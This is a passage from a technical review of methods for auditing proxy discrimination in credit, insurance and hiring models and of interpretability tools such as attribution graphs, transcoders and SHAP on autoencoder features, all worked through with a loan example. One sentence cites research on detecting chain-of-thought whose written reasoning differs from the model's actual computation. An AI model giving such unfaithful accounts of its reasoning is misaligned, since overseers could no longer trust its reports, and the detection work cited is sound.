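#### Tests with known and unknown proxies

Adler and colleagues first used 6,000 artificial cases in two classes. Feature A was the row number, which determined the class. B was twice A, and C was minus A. The decision tree they trained used only A. The table gives the tree's accuracy after removing each feature, first with an earlier method that measures direct influence and then with gradient feature auditing.

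| Feature removed | Direct audit | Gradient feature auditing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random number | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so the method correctly treats B and C as stand-ins for A. It also assigns a small influence to the random number, although the tree doesn't use it and its correlation with the class is due to chance.

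For poor models, accuracy is a noisy measure, because altering a feature can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Adler and colleagues therefore also count how many of the model's own predictions stay the same. These are the results for a decision tree trained on the census income data, with a score for how well the other features predict each one:

| Feature removed | Same predictions, direct audit | Same predictions, gradient feature auditing | Predictability |
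|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Education as a number | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Race | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Capital gains | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Survey weight | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The two versions of education contain the same information and get the same score. Sex has no measurable direct influence, but obscuring it changes 13% of the predictions.

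Judging by the last two rows, part of each score probably comes from the disturbance that the alterations cause. Obscuring capital gains changes 44% of the predictions, while the direct audit changes only 6%. Proxies cannot easily explain this gap, because the other features hardly predict capital gains. The survey weight appears to matter more than sex, although it is the census office's estimate of how many people a record represents. The scores for sex and race may also include some error from the alterations. An auditor could estimate the size of this error by adding an irrelevant column and auditing it.

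Altering one feature at a time can also leave information about the removed attribute in the data, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree for women and always differ for men, and each is "yes" for half the women and half the men. Neither feature predicts sex by itself, so the method changes nothing, but anyone's sex can be worked out from the two together.

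### Disentangled influence audits

Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, measure indirect influence for individuals. Their method separates the attribute from everything else in a person's data, so that an auditor can change the attribute and see what happens to the features that go with it. It trains three neural networks together:

- The encoder compresses a person's features into a short list of numbers, the code.
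- The adversary tries to predict the attribute from the code.
- The decoder receives the code and the attribute, and tries to reconstruct the original features.

Training rewards the encoder when the decoder succeeds and the adversary fails. With x as the features, p as the attribute and hats for the networks' estimates, the encoder minimises

MSE(x, x̂) − β · MSE(p, p̂)

where MSE is the mean squared error and β sets how much the adversary's failure counts. If training works, the code contains no usable information about the attribute, so the decoder has to take that information from p.

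The auditor then feeds the decoder's output into the model under audit and treats the decoder and that model as a single model whose inputs are the attribute and the code. The attribute is now a direct input, so ordinary SHAP can measure its contribution.

For the loan, a perfect code would consist of c1, the tenure a person would have had without a break, and c2, the part of income that tenure does not predict. With b = 1 for people who took a break and 0 for everyone else, the decoder and the bank's formula combine to

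score = 50 + 8·c1 + 3·c2 − 12·b

The applicant has c1 = −1.5, c2 = 2 and b = 1, which gives 32 as before. SHAP assigns the break −12 when the applicant is compared with someone who took no break, or −8 when compared with the average applicant. The causal graph gave the same contributions.

#### Why the scores do not add up

An auditor who wants to measure the influence of several features has to train new networks for each one, because each feature needs a code that contains no information about it. The scores therefore come from different models. An indirect audit can also count the same influence twice. Marx and colleagues give the example of a feature that accounts for half of the direct influence and a perfect copy that accounts for none. An indirect audit gives both the same influence.

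In the loan example, separate audits with the average baseline would give −24 for tenure, −14 for income and −8 for the career break. These add up to −46, although the applicant's score is only 18 points below average. The figure for tenure includes the effect of the income that goes with it, and the figure for income includes 2 points for the short tenure that a low income suggests. Marx and colleagues argue that it still makes sense to compare features with one another.

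#### Results and error measures

The first test used a model that calculates x + y. Its inputs also included 2x, x², 2y, y² and three versions of an irrelevant random number c, all with a weight of zero. Direct SHAP gave credit only to x and y. With a perfect code written by hand, the indirect audit gave the same influence to all six features based on x or y, and none to those based on c. With trained networks, the pattern was similar but noisier, and the audit sometimes attributed influence to c.

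Three error measures help an auditor to judge whether the networks are good enough:

- Reconstruction error is the difference between the original features and the decoder's version of them.
- Prediction error is the difference between the model's outputs for the original and for the reconstructed features.
- Disentanglement error is the adversary's mean squared error divided by the attribute's variance. A value near 1 means that the adversary does no better than guessing the average. A value below 1 means that the code still contains information about the attribute, so the audit may have missed some influence.

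In the x + y test, the features based on c had large prediction errors in some cases, which is consistent with the influence wrongly assigned to them. A good disentanglement score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better adversary might still find information about the attribute.

The second test used dSprites, a collection of small images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The model recognised hearts with 97% accuracy. It receives only pixels, so shape, size and position cannot be audited directly. The indirect audit correctly ranked shape first and gave the other properties almost no influence, but shape's scores were also too small for a model that recognises hearts so well. The prediction and disentanglement errors were high, which was a sign that the scores might be unreliable.

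On the census income data, sex had substantially more indirect than direct influence, and nationality also had indirect influence that the direct audit missed. The new scores varied more than those from gradient feature auditing, which put most features close to zero. Marx and colleagues consider this an advantage, but nobody knows the true indirect influences in these data, so the variation does not show that the new scores are more accurate.

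### Proxy use inside a model

Another approach is to search the program itself for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the output. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) call the presence of such a calculation proxy use.

They explain the idea with a shop that advertises baby products. The shop can use a customer's pregnancy status directly, or infer it from purchases such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. It can also hide the inference by sending the same advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and never look at advertisements. Recipients are then no more likely to be pregnant than anyone else, so comparing results between groups doesn't reveal the inference, even though the program still makes it.

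The strength of a proxy X for an attribute Z is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [ H(X | Z) + H(Z | X) ] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if X and Z are independent. X and Z must each predict the other, because otherwise a customer's whole purchase history would count as a proxy for pregnancy just because it contains the relevant purchases. To find the influence of a step, we treat its result as an input and measure its input influence.

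Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues prove that the program's text is necessary. No definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model that is influenced by the attribute as an input uses the attribute.
- This remains true if an exact prediction from other inputs replaces the attribute.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute does not use it.

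A proxy can cancel out the attribute it stands for, which makes influence difficult to measure. Suppose a program returns z − u, and u equals z for everyone. Changing z alone changes the output, so z has influence. But if u replaces z, the program returns u − u, which is always zero, so the attribute appears to have no influence. The definition avoids this contradiction, but two programs with identical outputs can then get different verdicts.

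In one experiment, they trained a decision tree to predict income without marital status and found that "relationship" was a strong proxy for it. After they removed that feature and retrained the tree, it contained another proxy, a combination of age up to 31, one value of sex and a capital loss of at most 1,882.50 dollars. An auditor who had only deleted suspicious features would have missed this combination. They replaced parts of the tree with constants, which left most of it unchanged, instead of deleting three more features.

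Finding a proxy does not settle whether its use is wrong, and Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues leave that judgement to people. In a model of school grades, short study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but study time is obviously relevant to grades. In a model for contraceptive advertising in Indonesia, a low level of education was a proxy for religion, which is more troubling.

The bank's formula would probably pass their test for career breaks. Tenure varies for many reasons, so a short tenure is only weak evidence of a break. A break can therefore lower an applicant's score by 12 points even though no step in the program is a proxy for it.

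### Predictability, influence and cause

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a feature can reveal an attribute from whether a model uses that information. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a program that processes photographs may not act on it. Successfully predicting an attribute from a model's inputs is therefore evidence only that the inputs can reveal it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about insurance, where such a prediction shows that proxy discrimination is possible but not how much of it a particular pricing model contains.

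A test of capacity can still help a lender decide which features to examine. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works at the lending company Upstart, checks whether any range of a feature's values is strong evidence of membership in a group. An average measure can miss a value that is rare but identifies a few people with certainty. Sharma also adjusts for the size of the group. If a feature counted as a proxy only when some range of its values contained 95% group members, it would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for a group of 3%. Sharma fixes the factor B instead and calculates the threshold as

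T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π)

where π is the group's share of the population. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

Unlike capacity, gradient feature auditing and disentangled audits involve running the model and measuring how its output changes. If the bank's formula ignored both tenure and income, these methods would give the career break zero influence, however well tenure and income predicted it. But neither method shows whether the attribute caused the differences that the method removes. Suppose breaks do not shorten tenure, and people in insecure jobs have both more breaks and shorter tenures. The data could look exactly the same, and a disentangled audit would still give −12 for the break, even though this applicant would have scored 32 with or without it.

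Whether this matters depends on the complaint. An applicant who argues that they were refused the loan because of the break needs a causal claim, but a group that objects to a rule's unequal results may not need one. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a European ruling against a pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. In Spain in 2012, more than 80% of part-time workers were women. The court did not need to know why women worked part-time to find indirect discrimination. European law does allow such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

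#### Inferring an attribute and being affected by it

Research on insurance isolates a narrower kind of indirect influence. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains that calculating a price without gender implicitly involves inferring the customer's gender from the other features. Suppose expected claims are 400 euros for women and 600 for men, half of all customers are women, and 80% of part-time workers are women. If part-time work has no other connection with claims, the best price for a part-time worker is 0.8 · 400 + 0.2 · 600 = 440 euros. A "discrimination-free" price weights both sexes equally for every customer, which gives 500 euros. The 60-euro difference comes entirely from inferring gender from part-time work.

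*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes this price as free of both direct and indirect influence, but the price would still reflect the effect of the career break. If tenure and income fully determine an applicant's risk, knowing about the break doesn't change the risk estimate, so the two prices are the same. The applicant still pays for the shorter tenure and lower income that the break caused. An auditor therefore has to state whether "indirect" means that a model infers the attribute or that the attribute changed the person's other features.

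#### Two models that agree on every real person

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic instead of statistics to look for proxies in a single decision. They find a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, then check whether everyone who fits those facts belongs to the same group. In their example, a classifier trained on German data rated a man named Yahya a good credit risk. The explanation lists five facts, including that he is single and wants the loan for a car. It does not mention gender, but it applies only to men because the data contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car.

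Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever such a proxy exists, one can build two models that make the same decision about every real person, even though only one counts as biased under the usual test of changing the protected attribute alone. This strengthens the case for looking beyond direct influence. However, their method depends on rules without exceptions, and a combination missing from one dataset may just be rare.

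### Audits of working systems

The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to help select students for checks. Its only inputs were type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Students in vocational education, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Holstege and colleagues report that the system scored more than 350,000 people and disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background for more than ten years before anyone noticed. In 2024 the government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

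Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on migration background. Their program repeatedly divides students into clusters with different rates of high-risk scores, then checks the differences on students it has not yet used. The worst-affected cluster contained more students in vocational education and more who lived near their parents, which matched the disadvantaged groups in the official statistics. This is largely because the scoring rule penalised those students. An auditor could use the clusters to decide which groups to investigate, but only the official statistics linked those groups to migration.

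*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* gives each candidate the advantaged group's values for a list of protected attributes and proxies, and records how much the score changes. On the census income data, the average change was −8.0 points for the disadvantaged group and +7.5 for the privileged one. The +7.5 is hard to reconcile with the method, because replacing privileged values with privileged values should change little. The audit also scored 0.963 at detecting decisions that the attributes had reversed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it used the same replacement to define a reversed decision and to detect one, so a high score was almost certain.

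This audit also misses any proxy not on its list. In the loan example, an auditor might list only tenure and replace it with the average for people without a break, x1 = 0.5. The score would rise by 7 points to 39, and the bank would still refuse. The replacement adds 3.5 years of tenure, although the break took away only 1.5, and it doesn't restore the lost income.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents Condor, which combines two tests of a ranking. One checks whether the ranking depends on the attribute at all, and the other checks whether it still does after accounting for the features relevant to the task. For the loan, only the first test should find a connection with career breaks, which suggests the influence runs through tenure and income. But the result would be the same if insecure jobs explained both the breaks and the short tenures, so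 Condor can't distinguish between these explanations either.

Most of these audits require data on who belongs to which group. Lenders often do not record race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. If two equally large groups are actually 12 points apart and the estimate misclassifies a random 20% of each, the measured gap shrinks to 7.2 points. When the errors are not random, the audit can also overstate the gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that errors linked to where people live and how well off they are can produce signs of unfairness that do not come from discrimination.

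## Direct and indirect effects between features inside a neural network

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads an applicant's letter and answers "approve" or "refuse". The network computes thousands of intermediate quantities between the words of the letter and the answer. One might respond to mentions of a career break, and another to signs of a low income. If the first activates the second, the career break affects the answer indirectly, just as tenure affects the score through income.

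The analyst had to assume the direction of the arrow between tenure and income. Inside a network, anyone with access to the weights can calculate the arrows, and their direction is certain because earlier layers feed later ones. An analyst can also measure natural direct and indirect effects by recording every intermediate value, changing one of them and running the network again on the same text. But an arrow from "career break" to "low income" inside the network shows only that one feature affects the other in the model, not that career breaks lower people's pay.

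Researchers treated networks as causal models before they had methods for interpreting the intermediate steps. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) describes an earlier method that translates a network into an equivalent causal model. The paper's own method estimates each input's average effect from observed inputs and outputs alone, so it does not show which intermediate steps carried the effect.

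### Finding features inside a network

Single neurons are poor units for this analysis because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a weighted sum of learned patterns, which researchers also call features. Its training discourages using many patterns at once, so only a few are active at any word. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

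In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use such features to study text classifiers. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, one feature responds to sports statistics. Their tool plots the feature's activity against the predicted probability of each topic. The plot shows only a correlation, so the feature might accompany a prediction without contributing to it.

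To trace effects between features, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a transcoder in place of a block of neurons. The transcoder predicts the block's output from its input. An analyst can then calculate how one feature affects the next without following every neuron between them.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic. They studied a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph explains one predicted word in one text. The method works as follows:

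1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Substitute it for the network's blocks of neurons to get a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the text and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position in the text takes from the others. Freeze these patterns, along with the factors that rescale the network's activity.
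3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the original neurons' output and the transcoder's.
4. Draw a node for each word, active feature, error term and candidate answer.
5. Calculate the arrows between the nodes.
6. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.

The weight of an arrow from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

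Here a(s) is the source's activity, and the connection strength w(s → t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activity. Freezing the attention patterns and the rescaling factors makes these effects linear, so the values of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. The feature becomes active if this sum exceeds its threshold. Each arrow's value is therefore gradient times input, with an inactive source as the baseline.

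With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given text, because the error terms are specific to it. If the applicant changes a sentence in the letter, the analyst needs a new graph.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path to the answer runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote naming a sport, and another runs from the name through features about basketball. The features for the name also have a direct arrow to the answer, meaning that no other transcoder feature lies between them, although attention may still carry the information from one position to another.

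Other groups soon adopted the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open models, and Neuronpedia reports that several independent implementations reproduced many of the original findings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to image generation, but each graph explains one internal feature at one position and one generation step, not a whole image.

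### Adding up influence over all paths

Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and divide it by the total for all arrows into the same target. The resulting matrix A contains each source's share of each target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength. A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

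B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops.

The original loan formula can serve as a three-node example, with tenure as the input, income as an intermediate feature and the score as the output. Tenure predicts an income of −6, but the applicant's income is −4, so an error term supplies the other +2. (Real transcoder features never have negative activity, but the arithmetic is the same.)

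| Arrow | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure → income | −3 · 2 = −6 | 3/4 |
| Error → income | +2 | 1/4 |
| Tenure → score | −3 · 2 = −6 | 1/3 |
| Income → score | −4 · 3 = −12 | 2/3 |

Tenure's direct influence on the score is 1/3, from A. Its indirect influence is 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2, from A². No path is longer than two steps, so its total influence is 5/6. The error term's influence is the remaining 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6.

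These shares give two measures of a graph's quality. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the input rather than from error terms, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. The completeness score averages each node's error-free share, the share of its input that does not come from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The loan score has an error-free share of 1 and a weight of 1, and income has an error-free share of 3/4 and a weight of 2/3, so the completeness score is (1 + 2/3 · 3/4) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.90.

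Because the calculation uses absolute values, it measures how strong the paths are but not whether they reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose tenure's direct arrow to the score were +18 instead of −6. It would cancel the −18 that reaches the score through income, so tenure would have no net effect, but tenure's influence would rise to 0.6 + 0.4 · 3/4 = 0.9. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature favoured the applicant has to check the signed arrows.

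### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test its predictions on the original model. They change a feature's activity, insert the resulting change into the original, and check whether later features and the answer respond as predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the result. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

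Such tests are less demanding than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also usually picked the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and they kept the attention patterns frozen. An intervention will almost certainly confirm a direct arrow, because it largely repeats the calculation that produced the arrow. The tests are therefore informative mainly about whether the effect continues along the indirect paths.

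They also report more systematic checks on the 18-layer model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Texts where the replacement model, without error terms, predicts the same next word | 50% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity between the two models' responses, one layer after an intervention (1 = same direction) | About 0.8 |
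| Replacement score of an example graph | 0.61 |
| Completeness score of the same graph | 0.80 |

The correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 texts, is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model. But the two models' responses diverge considerably over later layers, so long indirect paths are less reliable than short ones. The replacement score also means that 39% of the influence in the example graph started from error terms.

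*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) improved the transcoder by letting it distribute a fixed number of active features across the layers. For the model Qwen3-8B, this gave an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 texts, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same number of active features. The completeness scores were 0.902 and 0.894. A high replacement score does not guarantee that a transcoder reproduces the neurons' output accurately. A transcoder of the older type was the least accurate but had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features, 452 instead of 360.

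#### Features that switch on or off

The graphs contain only features that were active before an intervention, but an intervention can activate others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens, using pairs of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small language models. In the main test, each autoencoder kept 16 of its 32,768 features active. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 84% of cases.

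The standard graph predicted the changes in feature activity with a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li used the predicted changes to select the active features again, the error fell to 0.121.

The corrected graph was nevertheless worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted activities into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected graph, 0.146 for the standard one and 0.237 for predicting no change. The autoencoder cannot reproduce all of a layer's activity, and the part it misses also changes in the real model, which cancels some of the effect. Predicting features accurately is therefore not enough to predict a decision.

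Li recommends running the model again to find the effect of a few specific changes. On a graphics processor, the corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds to predict 48 interventions, while running the relevant part of the model took 2.93 milliseconds.

The graph also depends on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Li could reconstruct 85% of one autoencoder's graph from the features of another, but only 47% when the second graph kept just its active features. Two analysts could therefore explain the same decision with noticeably different graphs.

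### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns can leave the most interesting part of a classification unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because the model does this through attention, which the graph treats as given. A graph of the bank's model could similarly show that a sentence about a career break influenced the refusal without showing why the model attended to it so strongly.

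Error terms can also hide the explanation. In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Error terms have no incoming arrows, although in the original network they also depend on the words. Some of a word's indirect influence can therefore appear as unexplained error.

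A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. The suppressed features do not appear in the graph, although their absence helps to explain why the model answers. An analyst can add them by hand, but first has to suspect that they matter. Comparing a familiar name with an unfamiliar one helped the researchers find them.

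People usually read a much simpler diagram than the graph itself. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting, and they did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, with an earlier method, about 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

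#### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can also reproduce a network's output by a different method from the network's own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original network treats that input like any other. Adding a penalty for differences between the two models' slopes mostly fixed the problem, but only in this very simple example.

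A transcoder can skip intermediate steps, which is a more worrying error for direct and indirect effects. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logic network whose method of computation is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a chain of steps with several one-step effects. In the bank example, when income follows tenure exactly, the bank's formula is equivalent to 50 + 8·x1. If a transcoder similarly replaced the bank's formula with this one, tenure's indirect effect would appear to be direct.

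Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in a real model. For a text about capitals, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but they acknowledge that it hides an interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which the original model may use.

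*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can never rule out such errors, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test. Interventions provide better evidence because researchers observe their effects in the original model, but they test only the paths that researchers choose to change.

### Testing SHAP on autoencoder features

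A classifier can also take attribution graphs as input. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses them this way to detect when a model's written reasoning differs from the computation behind its answer. A simpler approach applies SHAP or gradient methods directly to the internal features, without building a graph. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether the resulting contributions match the features' measured effects.

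They used sentences from film reviews, the language model GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers on these features to recognise positive and negative reviews. A linear classifier labelled 76.1% of sentences correctly, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features labelled 73.5% correctly. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions.

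The causal effects were measured by changing one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recording how the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word changed. The contributions explain the added classifiers, so a contribution can be correct for a classifier and still not match the measured effect if GPT-2 doesn't use the feature in the same way.

For the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. For SHAP, the correlation between the size of a feature's average contribution and the size of its effect was 0.28. The correlation for direction was −0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the test was repeated with ten random selections of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction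 for the number of tests. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify the features that matter in the language model.

#### Contributions to one sentence and average contributions

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared local contributions, calculated for one sentence, with global ones, averaged over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local contributions and the 20 with the largest global ones, and removed each feature in turn. The table shows how well the size of the contributions matched the size of the effects of removal.

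| Features compared | Classifier | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | Linear | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| All selected | Neural | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Active only | Linear | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Active only | Neural | 0.077 | 0.371 |

Local contributions seem far better in the first two rows because they reflect which features are active. Most features with a large global contribution are inactive in any particular sentence, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features, the difference between local and global contributions is not significant for the linear classifier, and global contributions do better for the neural one. Local contributions still contain some information about importance, since their correlations with the effects were 0.184 and 0.150 after a statistical adjustment for how active each feature was.

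Local contributions still predicted the direction of an effect better than global contributions did. Among active features, the correlations for local contributions were 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural one, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for global contributions. This is a weak result for local contributions, because most of the gap comes from the negative global correlations.

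For the linear classifier, another reason averaging destroys the direction is that the baseline is itself an average, so a feature's positive and negative contributions cancel out over many sentences. In the loan example, tenure's contributions average zero over all applicants, whatever its weight. In the experiment, the average contributions reflect only a chance difference between the 2,000 sentences and the 100 that supplied the baseline. The weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, much better than the average contributions.

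#### Adding and deleting a word

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of sentences by adding a clause with a positive or negative word or by deleting the only such word. They then checked whether they could use the contributions to identify the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, local SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

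Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a linear classifier gives an inactive feature the same contribution in every sentence, so a feature that the deletion switched off looks the same as it would in a sentence that never contained the word.

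## When feature attributions are wrong, unstable or in conflict

In Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests on film reviews, a feature's contribution often predicted poorly the effect of changing that feature. Classifiers of loan applicants and patients have the same problem. Random sampling and poorly chosen settings cause some of the errors, but others remain even when a program calculates every contribution exactly.

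### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant who learns that income contributed −12 points may conclude that a slightly higher income would have raised the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, without further assumptions about the model, such a conclusion may be no more reliable than a guess. Their theorem has these conditions:

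- The attribution method has the efficiency property. It is also linear in the following sense: if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The baseline includes values of the feature beyond the range of changes that the user is interested in.
- The class of possible models is rich. Any behaviour close to the applicant can occur together with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

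The user sees only the contribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers the score". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among all possible models. For any rule that the user applies to the contribution,

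specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the first description gives 1 and 0. These rules ignore the contribution, yet no way of interpreting it achieves a better combination.

The proof relies on the distance between the applicant and the baseline. Under efficiency, the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline prediction. Altering the model far from the applicant changes the baseline prediction, and so the contribution, but not the model's behaviour near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can therefore occur with any contribution.

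Three models that use only income illustrate this. The applicant has x2 = −4, and the baseline is the average applicant, with x2 = 0. Each model's score changes linearly between the points in the table.

| Model | Score at x2 = −4 | Score at x2 = −3 | Score at x2 = 0 | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 41 | 50 | −12 |
| B | 38 | 35 | 50 | −12 |
| C | 38 | 41 | 38 | 0 |

Income contributes −12 in both models A and B, but an extra 1,000 euros of income would bring the applicant above the threshold of 40 in A and further below it in B. Models A and C treat the applicant identically up to an income of x2 = −3, but income contributes −12 in A and nothing in C.

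The theorem concerns the worst case, and few banks would use a model like B, so it does not show that contributions are uninformative about the models people train. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, so it also does not show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it. However, these requirements do not help a user predict the effect of a change.

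Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case in a much simpler class of models, a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in between 25% and 50% of these models. This result requires a baseline that averages zero, a condition their statement of the result omits. With a fixed baseline of 0.9 and n = 2, the sign would be wrong for fewer than 1% of the models, because the slope changes little between the baseline and the case.

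#### Tests with known answers

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks cause the same difficulty, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test cases. For each case, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and which features had unusually large effects.

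SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simple slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

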